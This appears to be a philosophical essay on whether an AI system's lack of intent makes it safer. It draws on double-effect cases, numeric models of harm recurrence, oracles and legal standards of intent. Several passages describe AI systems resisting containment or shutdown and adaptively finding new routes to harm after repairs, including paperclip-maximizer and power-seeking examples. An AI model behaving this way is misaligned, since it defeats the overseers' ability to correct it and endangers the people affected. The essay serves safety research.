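Someone who intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including when to attack and what bombs to use. If he learns before take-off that the enemy has moved the children to a village ten miles away, he must find the village and plan a route to it. Strategic Bomber would have nothing to work out if he heard the same news, because he never had to find a way to kill the children.

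An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Bratman's example is a troop movement that would help the war effort but would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber can't order it without giving up his plan for the raid. Strategic Bomber can order it, since the munitions plant would still be there after the children left, and if anything the evacuation gives him an extra reason to do so.

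Finally, someone who intends a result adjusts their actions to bring it about. Suppose both pilots are in the air when they hear that buses are taking the children to another school. Terror Bomber changes course and follows the buses, while Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant.

Russell (2018), in *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences*, describes a later version of this view, on which intending an effect means being committed to following through. The agent doesn't reconsider whether to produce the effect, but works out how to produce it and acts on that reasoning until she has finished. A bomber who discovered that her bomb would not kill anyone would look for another way to kill people if she had intended the deaths, but would change nothing if she had merely foreseen them.

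Russell accepts that this is a real difference between the bombers but doubts that it is what makes an effect intended. He imagines a bomber whose commitment to destroying a factory makes her so nervous that her muscles tense and set off the bomb. Her commitment caused the destruction, but she did not destroy the factory intentionally. Russell proposes instead that an effect is intended only if the agent brought it about partly by using her knowledge of how to do so.

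This may well be a good objection to a definition of intention, but it does little to weaken the argument about safety. If the nervous bomber's bomb had missed, she would have come back with another, so people who live near the factory have as much reason to fear her as to fear a bomber with steady hands. To predict what she will do, we need to know what she is disposed to keep trying for, whether or not her last success counts as intentional.

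### Being guided by evil

Thomas Nagel makes a similar point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines that you have had a car accident on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. You run to a house where an old woman is looking after her grandchild. She has a car, but she is frightened of you and locks herself in the bathroom. You could make her tell you where the keys are by twisting the child's arm outside the door.

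If you twist the child's arm to carry out your plan, you are aiming at his pain. His cries should make you stop, but your plan requires that he be in pain. If he felt nothing, you would have to use more force or start on his other arm. Nagel concludes that to aim at evil, even as a means, is to let evil guide what you do, because you have to adjust your conduct to restore the evil whenever it falls below the level you need.

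Nagel uses this to explain why intended harm seems especially wrong. Evil should repel us, so a person who steers towards it goes against what makes it evil. He admits one could reply that the arm-twister is really guided by the good of rescuing his friends, and he doesn't think the conflict between these two points of view has a natural resolution.

We can accept what Nagel says about guidance without taking a side in that conflict. A thermostat and an incandescent bulb can both warm a room. If someone opens a window, the thermostat turns up the heating, while the bulb gives off the same heat and the room gets colder. The thermostat has no feelings and can't recognise evil, but it still responds to the temperature. An AI system could likewise maintain a harmful effect without being an agent we could sensibly blame.

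### Predictive significance

In the debate about permissibility, Scanlon calls this the predictive significance of intention. Lillehammer illustrates it with a broken promise. If I break a promise to you in order to harm you, my intention may affect the consequences of breaking it, and it gives you reason to worry about what I will do next. Say I promised to drive you to the airport. If I forgot, you can probably call me and I will hurry over. But if I wanted you to miss your flight, I won't answer the phone, and you should also wonder whether I really posted your visa application.

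Scanlon's argument about the bombers depends on how much the pilots may have to decide for themselves. A missile follows its programming, whatever the programmer hoped to achieve. Pilots may have to adapt in flight because the weather changes or the target is better defended than they expected. A pilot might then have to choose between doing more damage to the munitions plant and killing more civilians, and his choice will depend on what he thinks the mission is for. Whoever assigns pilots to missions therefore has a reason to care about the pilots' aims, even if she cares only about how many people die.

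This is compatible with Thomson's thesis, which covers only acts with the same effects, because Scanlon's pilots are likely to cause different ones. Their intentions are evidence about those effects, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. If you knew it would rain, the barometer would add nothing. Similarly, if an engineer knew what a system would do in every situation, learning its aims would not change her estimate of the harm. But engineers almost never know this, and an aim is a compact guide to what a system will do in situations nobody has tried.

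The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the prime minister example in Scanlon and Dancy, where the commander asks about a single planned raid. Suppose he asks instead for permission to choose targets for the next month. The prime minister would be foolish not to find out what the commander hopes to achieve, and Thomson could agree, because the commander's aims will affect which targets he chooses and therefore who dies.

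### Examples that fix the outcome

McMahan describes a case that seems to point the other way. A commander has correctly decided that destroying a military facility is important enough to justify destroying the children's hospital beside it. He has two pilots. One would fly the mission for the right reason but is incompetent. He would probably be shot down, and if he got through he would probably miss. The other is almost certain to get through and hit the target, but he would drop the bomb only to destroy the hospital and spread terror. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him.

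McMahan allows that there are moral reasons against sending the terror bomber. The pilot will stain his own record, it may be worse for the victims to die wrongfully, and an act done with a wrongful intention may itself be a worse event. He thinks the success of the mission outweighs all of these. He doesn't list the danger that the pilot will do something other than bomb the facility, because the example rules it out by placing the facility and the hospital side by side, where one bomb destroys both.

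If the enemy evacuates the hospital while the plane is in the air, the terror bomber no longer has any reason of his own to hit the facility, and he has a reason to go looking for the children. The skill that made him the better choice for the fixed mission also makes him more likely to find them. A commander who foresaw a serious chance of an evacuation would have to weigh this risk against the chance that the incompetent pilot would achieve nothing.

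Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, notes that philosophers comparing Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber usually stipulate that both are equally likely to kill the civilians, provided that each does what he intends as a means. He calls this stipulation "pretty bizarre", because Terror Bomber intends to kill the civilians as a means, so he is certain to kill them if he does what he intends. Delaney instead assumes that Strategic Bomber has almost no chance of hitting the weapons without killing the civilians, and knows it.

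Either assumption makes sense in a debate about permissibility, where the cases should differ only in intention. But both rule out the circumstances in which an aim would affect the harm. So we can't use these examples to show that an agent's aims are irrelevant to how dangerous it is.

### An illustration with numbers

The following calculation illustrates how much an aim could add to the risk of harm, using numbers that are not estimates for any real system. Suppose a system has caused some harm and conditions then change. Let *s* be the probability that the original link between the system's conduct and the harm still holds. Let *r* be the probability that, if the link no longer holds, another way to cause the harm is available.

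A system that does not aim at the harm causes it again only if the original link survives, so the probability is *s*. A system that does aim at the harm causes it in that case too, but it also causes it if the link breaks and another route is open. The probability of this second possibility is (1 − *s*)*r*. The two totals are:

- without the aim: *s*
- with the aim: *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*

The absence of the aim is therefore worth (1 − *s*)*r*, which is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm.

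Suppose that *s* = 0.2 and that there are three other routes, each independently open with probability 0.5. All three are closed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so *r* = 0.875. The system without the aim causes the harm with probability 0.2. The system with the aim causes it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9. Both systems did the same damage before the change, but the system with the aim is now 4.5 times as likely to do it again.

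The result depends heavily on the number of routes and whether they open and close independently. With only one alternative the second figure would be 0.6, and with two it would be 0.8. If the three routes opened and closed together, three would be no better than one. The calculation also assumes that the system notices when a route closes and can find any route that is open, so *r* should be lower for an incompetent system and tend to rise with capability. There is no such increase for a system without the aim, unless its new abilities happen to create new side effects.

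Two of the examples from philosophy correspond to extreme values. Delaney's assumption about Strategic Bomber puts *s* close to 1, where the absence of an aim makes almost no difference. Scanlon's missile has no alternative routes, so *r* is 0 and the launcher's hopes make no difference after the launch. Scanlon's pilots, who may have to improvise, are in between.

### When the harm is only a means

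The formula treats the aim as fixed, which suits an agent that wants the harm for its own sake. Most of the agents in these examples want the harm as a means and will give it up if they no longer need it. Nagel's arm-twister stops when the grandmother tells him where the keys are. Terror Bomber turns back if the enemy surrenders while he is still in the air. An oracle that makes a bank fail only to make its forecast correct has no reason to persist if it can do equally well by forecasting that the bank will survive.

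We can allow for this by including the probability *q* that the agent still wants the harm once the original route has closed. Lacking the aim then lowers the probability of harm by (1 − *s*)*qr*. If *q* is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of harm for the system with the aim falls from 0.9 to 0.55. That is still well above the 0.2 for the system without the aim, but the gap has halved.

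An agent that gives up one harmful means may turn to another that is just as bad. If the enemy hides the children well enough, Terror Bomber may bomb a crowded market instead, because he wants terror and killing any civilians would cause it. Hiding the children may therefore only change who dies, whereas hiding them from Strategic Bomber would protect them without endangering anyone else. So an engineer who has blocked one harmful means should look for other harms that would serve the same purpose.

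An agent can also acquire a new harmful aim. The bomber in Russell's main example knows that her bomb will destroy a factory and kill twenty civilians, and that either effect would be enough to end the war. She values the two means equally. Suppose she intends to win by destroying the factory, then learns that it is too strong for her bombs. Nothing in her values would stop her from killing the civilians as a means instead. We can predict what she will try first from her present intention, but to predict what she will do after that, we also need to know what else she is willing to do.

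### An aim next door to the harm

Another complication is that an agent may aim at something narrower than the harm it causes. Delaney discusses a case from Mark Johnston in which an evil enemy is hidden in an impregnable fortress. The enemy can see out only through screens that show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and he will surrender if he sees that they have. The attackers detonate weapons over small civilian targets. The deaths don't contribute to his surrender, since the screens would look the same if the targets were empty.

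Delaney asks whether the attackers intend the deaths. He suggests that detonating a nuclear weapon over people is so close to killing them that a rational agent can't intend the detonation without intending the killing, though he admits that nobody has made this notion of closeness precise.

To predict harm, we can ask what the attackers would do if circumstances changed. If the people left, the attackers would detonate their weapons anyway and make no effort to bring the people back. But if a weapon failed to show up on the screens, they would set off another one, perhaps over a different town, and more people would die. So the attackers robustly pursue the detonations but not the deaths, which follow wherever people live under the weapons. An engineer who establishes that a system does not pursue the harm itself therefore still has to ask what it does pursue robustly, and how often the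 harm comes with it.

### The argument applied to AI

AI researchers have made versions of this argument about trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) distinguishes systems that lose their competence in unfamiliar conditions from systems that remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. It describes the second failure as potentially more dangerous, because a system that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent system risks causing accidents. In terms of the illustration, the competent system has a high *r*, while the incompetent one has no aim that would make *r* relevant. Experiments can test whether trained agents behave this way.

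*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a similar distinction between misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm. Because this distinction depends on what the system knows, misalignment covers both a system that aims at a harm and one that foresees the harm and accepts it as a side effect. The argument from robust pursuit gives a reason to separate these two cases as well, since only the system that aims at the harm will look for another way to cause it when developers block the first.

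In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up and hard to contain, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. A power-seeking system might resist the people who try to contain it, and might be more intelligent than they are.

Carlsmith's comparison matters because a repair also changes the conditions. Engineers who find a harmful side effect can remove whatever produced it and expect the harm to stop. If the system was aiming at the harm, it will look for another way to cause it after each repair. Suppose that, as in the illustration, the harm survives each change with probability 0.2 if the system lacks the aim and 0.9 if it has it. The probability that the harm survives three repairs in a row is then 0.2³ = 0.008 without the aim and 0.9³ = 0.729 with it.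 This calculation favors the argument by assuming that new routes keep appearing, when thorough engineers may eventually close them all. But ordinary safety engineering relies on finding faults and fixing them one at a time, and that works much less well against a system that adapts to the fixes.

### Why an oracle without aims would be safer

If this argument is right, an oracle is safer, other things being equal, if it has no aims about what happens in the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* comes close to this conclusion in emphasizing blindness to consequences. The same idea motivates the Scientist AI proposal, a plan for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

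In the bank story, suppose the government starts to guarantee deposits after the first failure. An alarming forecast on the front page would no longer start a run, because savers would know they will get their money back. An oracle that merely foresaw the first failure would keep answering questions, and the harm would stop. An oracle that aimed at the failure would have a reason to try another way of causing one. When an investor asked about the bank's largest borrower, it could forecast that the borrower was about to default. Other lenders might then refuse to renew the borrower's loans, causing a default that could bring down the bank.

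Confining a system to answering questions is meant to deal with this by leaving it very few routes, which lowers *r*. Removing the aim makes *r* irrelevant, so the two protections overlap. If *r* were only 0.1 and *s* were still 0.2, a confined system with the aim would cause the harm with probability 0.28, and removing the aim would lower that by only 0.08.

However, each question someone asks an oracle may open a route, and a popular oracle gets many questions. If each question independently had a 1% chance of providing a usable route, the chance of at least one after 300 questions would be about 95%. Confinement may keep an oracle safe enough if one cautious editor consults it once a year, but it gives much weaker protection if thousands of people consult it every day. It then matters far more whether the oracle is aiming at anything.

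## The case that a lack of intent protects very little

Suppose the engineer is satisfied that her oracle has no aims about banks or anything else in the world. She no longer has to fear that it will look for a new way to ruin a bank each time she blocks the old one. But she still doesn't know how many banks its answers will ruin as a side effect, even if none of its operators wants a bank to fail. Some people think the number could be almost as high as if the oracle were trying to ruin them.

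### Side effects that follow an aim around

When a system doesn't aim at a harm, the probability that it repeats the harm after conditions change is lower by (1 − *s*)*r*, where *s* is the probability that the original link to the harm survives the change, and *r* is the probability that another route is open if it doesn't. If *r* is 0.875, this reduction is large when *s* is 0.2 but small when *s* is 0.95. In the second case, a system that aims at the harm causes it again with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.875, or about 0.99, while a system without the aim still causes it with probability 0.95.

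*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) gives an example of such a tight link, in which your only defence against an attacker is to shoot him at close range with a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas can say that you foresee his death but intend only to incapacitate him. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two so finely, but the attacker's chances of survival are the same either way.

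Links like this can last because the harm comes with the aim however the aim is achieved, as the deaths came with the detonations outside the fortress. Or suppose Strategic Bomber's target is a poison gas plant, the enemy always builds it near a town, and any strike releases the gas. Each time the enemy moves the plant, the bomber strikes it again and kills people in another town, although he doesn't seek their deaths.

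As a rough example, suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of still achieving its aim after a change, and the harm accompanies the aim 95% of the time. The harm then recurs with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is much closer to the 0.9 for an intended harm than to the 0.2 for a side effect loosely linked to the aim.

An oracle could have the same problem if its training made it limit every answer to one sentence. It might forecast that a bank will fail but leave out that the bank has two years to raise new capital, and readers would panic. It would leave out the equivalent fact about the next bank too. If the editor asked for a full paragraph, the oracle might still write only one sentence.

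This argument works best over a short period. If conditions change ten times and each change independently leaves the harm in place with probability 0.95, the harm survives all ten with probability 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the system that aims at the harm. After fifty changes, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.73. Someone can also break the link on purpose. If the editor prints a standard note about the bank's options under each forecast, the oracle's brevity no longer causes the harm, and the oracle has no reason to get around the note.

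### Harm from indifference

*But why would the AI kill us?* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known line that the AI doesn't hate you or love you, but you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky has also argued that, for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, because the machine could have used your atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who quotes this version in a blog post answering a list of Yudkowsky's claims, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

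The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the paperclip example famous. He argues that we should assume a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, will be able to achieve whatever goals it has. If its goals leave people out, their survival depends on whether they happen to be in the way.

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent machine might not let us live, even if it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill us. It would still have a reason to use what we live on, since there is a lot of energy in the biosphere.

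Strategic Bomber is not indifferent in this sense. He worried about the children before he took off, and he would welcome their evacuation. An indifferent bomber with the same target would not delay the raid by an hour to let them leave. Neither bomber intends the deaths, but people near the target would be safer with the first.

The same difference arises in an oracle's choice of answers. Suppose it has ten answers that are equally good by its own standard, and three of them would start a bank run. A malicious oracle always picks one of the three, an indifferent one does so 30% of the time, and one that gives any weight to the harm never does. Now suppose that one of the harmful answers is slightly shorter than the rest and the oracle prefers short answers. The indifferent oracle will pick that answer every time, as a malicious one might, even though the run is still only a side effect of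 its preference for short answers.

The paperclip version of the argument makes the strong assumptions that the machine's goal has no natural stopping point and that the machine has the power to take what it wants from people who object. An oracle that has answered the editor's question may have no use for more resources. The version about ties and slight advantages needs neither assumption, so it applies to quite modest systems.

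The paperclip machine probably wouldn't stay free of harmful intent either. Once people try to switch it off, disabling them becomes a means to making more paperclips. A system that is initially indifferent to people can therefore come to intend them harm without any change in its goal.

The philosopher Prinzing suggests remedying indifference directly, by instructing a superintelligent system to love humanity. He thinks most final goals we could give such a system have "perverse instantiations", ways of achieving the goal that its designers would hate. His proposal conflicts with the idea that an oracle is safer without aims about the world, because loving humanity involves a very large one. If the instruction went slightly wrong, a capable system would robustly pursue something close to, but different from, our good. A more modest option is for the oracle to count harm against an answer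 when it chooses what to say, without also aiming to improve the world.

### A million answers

A harmful side effect that follows only one answer in 10,000 can still do a lot of harm if a system gives enough answers. An economist who published twenty forecasts a year would cause harm at that rate about once in 500 years. An oracle with the same rate that answers a million questions will cause 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 harms on average. If the harms are independent, the total will almost always be between 70 and 130.

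It may be hard to see that anything is wrong. Suppose the million questions come from 1,000 operators who ask 1,000 each. About 90% of the operators will see no harm, and only about five will see harm more than once. Almost everyone who sees a bank fail will see it happen once and can reasonably attribute it to bad luck. The pattern shows only after somebody pools the operators' reports.

The harms may not be independent, because every copy of a model shares the same faults. Suppose an oracle has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes one answer in a hundred harmful. Over a million answers, the expected number of harms is 100, the same as for an oracle that causes harm once in 10,000 answers, but the actual number will be either zero or about 10,000. The flaw is easier to detect, however. A trial of 1,000 answers would almost certainly reveal it if it were there, but would have less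 than a 10% chance of catching a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

The scale argument shows that a lack of intent is not enough to make a widely used oracle safe, but not that it is worth little, because scale multiplies intended harms too. If an oracle that aimed at the harm caused it in one answer in 1,000, it would cause 1,000 harms over a million answers, and removing the aim would prevent 900 of them.

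### What else double effect requires

The physician with the kidney-stone patient could not excuse a lethal dose by saying he didn't intend the death. *Bioethics in Brief* likewise warns that double effect alone cannot determine what is right or wrong.

The requirement of proportion involves more than weighing total good against total harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Cataldo, who reports that the Catholic tradition considers how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. In war, customary humanitarian law also requires taking constant care to spare civilians, warning them of attacks where circumstances permit, and moving them away from military targets where feasible. The encyclopedia notes that philosophers' examples of justified bombing never mention a duty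 to warn or move civilians.

A justification can also expire. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that doctors once might have had an adequate reason to risk hastening a patient's death to relieve pain. Doctors now have better methods of adjusting the dose and can relieve the pain without that risk, so the old reason no longer justifies taking it. Meeting the condition therefore requires continuing to look for safer alternatives.

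Strategic Bomber may be able to meet these conditions, because he weighed the children's deaths against the enemy's loss of the plant and can do so again if the facts change. An oracle that does no such weighing cannot meet them, even if we are sure that it intends no harm.

The conclusion also holds for the people around the oracle, even if it seems unfair to apply a principle about permissibility to an oracle that can't respond to moral reasons. A thermometer can't weigh harms against benefits either, and that is fine because a nurse reads it and decides what to do. The editor can do the same for one forecast about one bank, but nobody can do it separately for a million answers, so the builders have to weigh whole classes of answers in advance. They might decide, for example, that forecasts about a bank's solvency go to a regulator before anyone else sees them. If neither the oracle nor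 anyone else weighs the harms against the benefits, nobody can claim the protection of double effect.

According to the encyclopedia, some critics of double effect go further and argue that once we spell out the principles that make a particular harm proportionate, those principles are enough to justify it. Defenders can reply that the doctrine also forbids some proportionate harms when they are intended. Even if the defenders are right, a lack of intent removes only one objection to an act, and any objections based on proportion remain.

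### Three systems that all lack intent

"No intent" covers systems that behave very differently. One oracle foresees that its forecast will start a bank run, counts this against giving the forecast, and gives it anyway because savers need the warning. A second foresees the run just as well, but this doesn't affect its answer. A third has no representation of depositors, like the small network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained only on company labels.

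Lawyers have names for some of these differences. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that recklessness in UK law requires the accused to be aware of the risk and act anyway. Negligence covers people who were not aware of it but should have been. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a form of criminal intent that covers harm the agent does not desire but foresees as virtually certain. Someone who foresees a harm and ignores it may therefore be reckless or worse, while someone who never thought of it is at most negligent.

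Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts could use evidence of an AI system's pursuit of goals in place of intent, its ability to make predictions in place of foresight, and its built-in safeguards in place of the care that the law expects. An oracle that predicts bank runs accurately but has no safeguard that uses those predictions would show foresight without care.

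Ignoring a foreseen harm is the worst of the three cases for blame, but the worst for safety is probably a harm that the system does not represent. If an oracle foresees the bank run, the editor can ask it what will happen if he prints its answer, and engineers can try to make it take that prediction into account when it chooses its words. If the oracle has no representation of depositors, neither asking it nor telling it to take more care will help. People have to discover the harm themselves, often after it has happened. An oracle that weighs the harm may weigh it badly, but its builders can at least examine how much weight it gives the harm and argue about whether that is right.

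This ranking depends on the oracle reporting what it foresees. If it doesn't, the editor gets no more warning from the oracle than from the blind one, and the oracle is better equipped to start using runs as a means. Blindness protects against that, but it leaves noticing side effects entirely to people.

Builders could also limit what a system foresees in order to avoid blame. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) notes that criminal law punishes wilful blindness more severely than innocent ignorance. A person is wilfully blind when they avoid finding something out for fear of getting into more trouble. A company that kept depositors out of its oracle's model so that nobody could accuse it of foreseeing a bank run would be in a similar position.

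### Judging AI by objective standards

Many legal rules make liability depend on intent, which creates a problem when a machine causes the harm. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) observes that generative AI can cause harms similar to those people cause, but without human intention. The report points out that treating the system as an employee, and holding its user liable as the employer, would still leave the question of intent, because whether there was a wrong at all can depend on what the employee intended.

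Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depended on intention, people might escape it by using a program. To prevent this, they recommend two methods the law already uses for people. Where a rule requires intention, courts should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts should also hold the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, regardless of what those people intended.

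The law sometimes protects human defendants with a subjective standard. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the speaker understood he was making people fear for their safety. The Court worried that an objective test would deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit.

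In their main example, a language model falsely attributes a list of crimes to a real person. They compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. The model's designers would have duties to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output and keep updating it. A court that took this approach to the bank story would ask what the oracle's makers did to learn how readers react to published forecasts. It would not need to decide what the oracle was trying to do.

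Ayres and Balkin come close to the scale argument when they discuss copyright. American courts decide whether copying is fair by comparing one new work with one original. Ayres and Balkin doubt that this makes sense for a program that can produce endless new works, and would instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringement across all of them.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they have no mental states. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's mental state, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations. The criticism seems overstated, because Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs, and both papers place responsibility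 on people. But Gervais and Nay add that tort law treats intentional conduct differently partly because it indicates a different kind of risk.

They support this with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server while the researchers sabotaged it in four ways, including missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it succeeded more often when all four kinds of sabotage were active than when the sabotage was mild. This is reasonable evidence that such agents keep pursuing an assigned task despite obstacles. The experiment did not track side effects, so it can't show how much less persistent those would have been.

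*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes making oversight depend on how intentional a system's behaviour looks. It scores the behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, averages the scores, and recommends stricter controls as the average rises. The paper presents this as an unvalidated proposal. An oracle with no representation of depositors could score low on foresight and most of the other criteria, so it would get light supervision however many people used it. The paper also suggests limiting a system's planning depth to reduce its foresight. That might make the system less able to scheme, but it could also leave it causing harms it would otherwise have foreseen.

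There may also be nobody to hold to the standard. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, temple idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position, which is a serious problem for Ayres and Balkin's approach. The problem doesn't arise for an oracle that a company sells to newspapers.

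An objective standard can take account of what a system aims at. If a reasonable builder discovered that her oracle was trying to ruin banks, she would take different precautions than if the ruin were a side effect, because she would expect the oracle to adapt to whatever she did. Courts could therefore ignore the system's intentions when deciding guilt and still expect builders to investigate them as a source of risk.

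### Correcting a harm that nothing is pursuing

The best answer to this position is that an unaimed harm does not resist correction once someone notices it. The 0.95 figure for a closely linked side effect describes changes made for unrelated reasons, but engineers who know about the harm will choose a change that breaks the link. Suppose their repair reduces *s* to 0.1. The system without the aim then causes the harm again with probability 0.1, while the system with the aim does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.89. The difference between the two systems is now 79 percentage points, compared with 4 when *s* was 0.95.

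This reply also works well against the scale argument, because one repair can protect every later answer. It also explains why the one-sentence oracle is a nuisance rather than an adversary, since it will never try to get the editor's note removed.

The reply depends on someone noticing the harm, and a widely used system can do a lot of harm before anyone does. If an oracle causes a bank failure once in every 10,000 answers, and people recognise the pattern only after 20 failures, it will on average have given 200,000 answers by then. The reply also fails for a harm so large that nobody is left to repair it, the outcome that worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

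Correcting the harm may also threaten something the system does pursue. The bomber who follows the gas plant from town to town doesn't care whether people die, so he won't object if the enemy hands out gas masks. But if his own side tries to save the townspeople by grounding his plane, he has a reason to take off before the order arrives. Engineers can expect an easy repair when they can remove the harm without interfering with the system's aim, but if they have to block the aim to stop the harm, the system may resist as much as if it had intended the harm.

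## How to tell what an artificial system intends

Engineers need to know a system's aim to judge whether a repair will get in its way. Courts work out people's aims mostly from conduct. In the English murder case *R v Moloney*, the trial judge told the jury that they could not take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* quotes him and expresses hope that algorithms will be easier because people can look inside them. That may be true of a program that stores its predictions in readable form. But a large neural network has no component labelled "aims", and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that it is difficult to examine what real AI systems represent about causes and effects.

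Bratman explained intentions by their role in an agent's planning. Several AI researchers have instead defined them by what would have changed the agent's choice, which an outsider might be able to check.

### A bomb on a plane

The standard test case comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, but killing them is not his purpose.

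Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, turns this case into a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. The man owns the plane, and if he doesn't plant the bomb he will go shopping. When everything goes as he expects, the equations amount to this:

- The plane explodes if and only if he plants the bomb.
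- The insurer pays if and only if the plane explodes.
- The passengers die if and only if the plane explodes.

The model also includes the bomber's preferences. Ashton assigns a value of 100 to the payout, 1 to the shopping trip and some negative value to the deaths. Suppose the deaths have a value of −10, so the bomber minds them a little. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 10 = 90 to him and shopping is worth 1, so he plants it.

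We can use a causal model to answer questions that a record of past crashes can't. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-level hierarchy of questions that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether insurers tend to pay after planes explode. The second covers interventions, which set a variable from outside. For example, if a clerk paid the man by mistake, that would not make the plane explode, because payouts don't cause explosions. The highest level covers counterfactuals, which start from what actually happened and concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the dead passengers would have lived if the man had not blown up the plane.

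### What would have made the bombing pointless

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that you intend an effect if you would not have acted had your act made no difference to it.

Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of an action *a*, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by the probability the agent gives it. An agent that does *a* intends the action itself if it had an alternative and

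EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a′*) for every alternative *a′*.

In words, nothing else it could have done looked better. The man meets this condition, since 90 is more than 1.

For effects, we imagine that the agent does something else but some of the effects of *a* happen anyway. Let EU(*a′*; *O* as under *a*) be the expected utility of doing *a′* while the variables *O* keep the values that *a* would have given them. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* is part of some set *O′* for which

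EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*; *O′* as under *a*) for some *a′* in a chosen set of alternatives,

and no smaller set within *O′* would be enough. In words, if those effects were going to happen anyway, the agent could have done at least as well by doing something else, and every effect in the set is needed to make that true.

For the man with the bomb, the only alternative is to go shopping:

| What happens whatever he does | Value of going shopping | At least 90? |
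|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The payout | 1 + 100 = 101 | Yes |
| The explosion, and so the payout and the deaths | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes |
| The deaths alone | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |

He intends the payout, and he intends the explosion as his means to it. If lightning were about to destroy the plane and the insurer would pay for that, he would go shopping instead of planting his bomb. He doesn't intend the deaths, because if someone else were about to poison the passengers, he would still want the money and would still plant the bomb. Guaranteeing the deaths and the payout together would make shopping worth 91, but guaranteeing the payout is enough by itself, so the condition about smaller sets rules the deaths out. Ashton's own calculation fixes more variables than it needs to, and he allows in a footnote that fixing the payout alone may be enough, but the deaths are unintended either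 way.

Changing the −10 makes no difference as long as the man still plants the bomb. Guaranteeing the deaths gives him no reason to stay away, because it doesn't get him the money. On this definition, an effect that isn't part of how the bomb gets him the money is unintended, however terrible or certain it is.

The definition refers to sets because agents can have several reasons. Ashton imagines that the man has two insurance policies. If each pays 100, planting the bomb is worth 190. Guaranteeing one payout raises the value of shopping only to 101, so he would still plant the bomb, while guaranteeing both raises it to 201, so he would go shopping instead. Someone who checked the policies one at a time would conclude that he intended neither payout.

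A further condition picks out which result the agent is after. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she did not intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to bring about a particular value *o* only if *a* might produce it and

EU(*O* = *o*) ≥ EU(*O* = *o′*) for every other value *o′* that *a* might produce.

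Under this definition, the intended result is the best one the agent thinks its act could have. Ashton finds this extreme in some situations, since someone may be aiming for a good result rather than the best one. He also asks what value the man should give to an impossible situation in which the insurer pays and the plane is intact. The definition requires such a value, but it isn't obvious that anyone's preferences include one.

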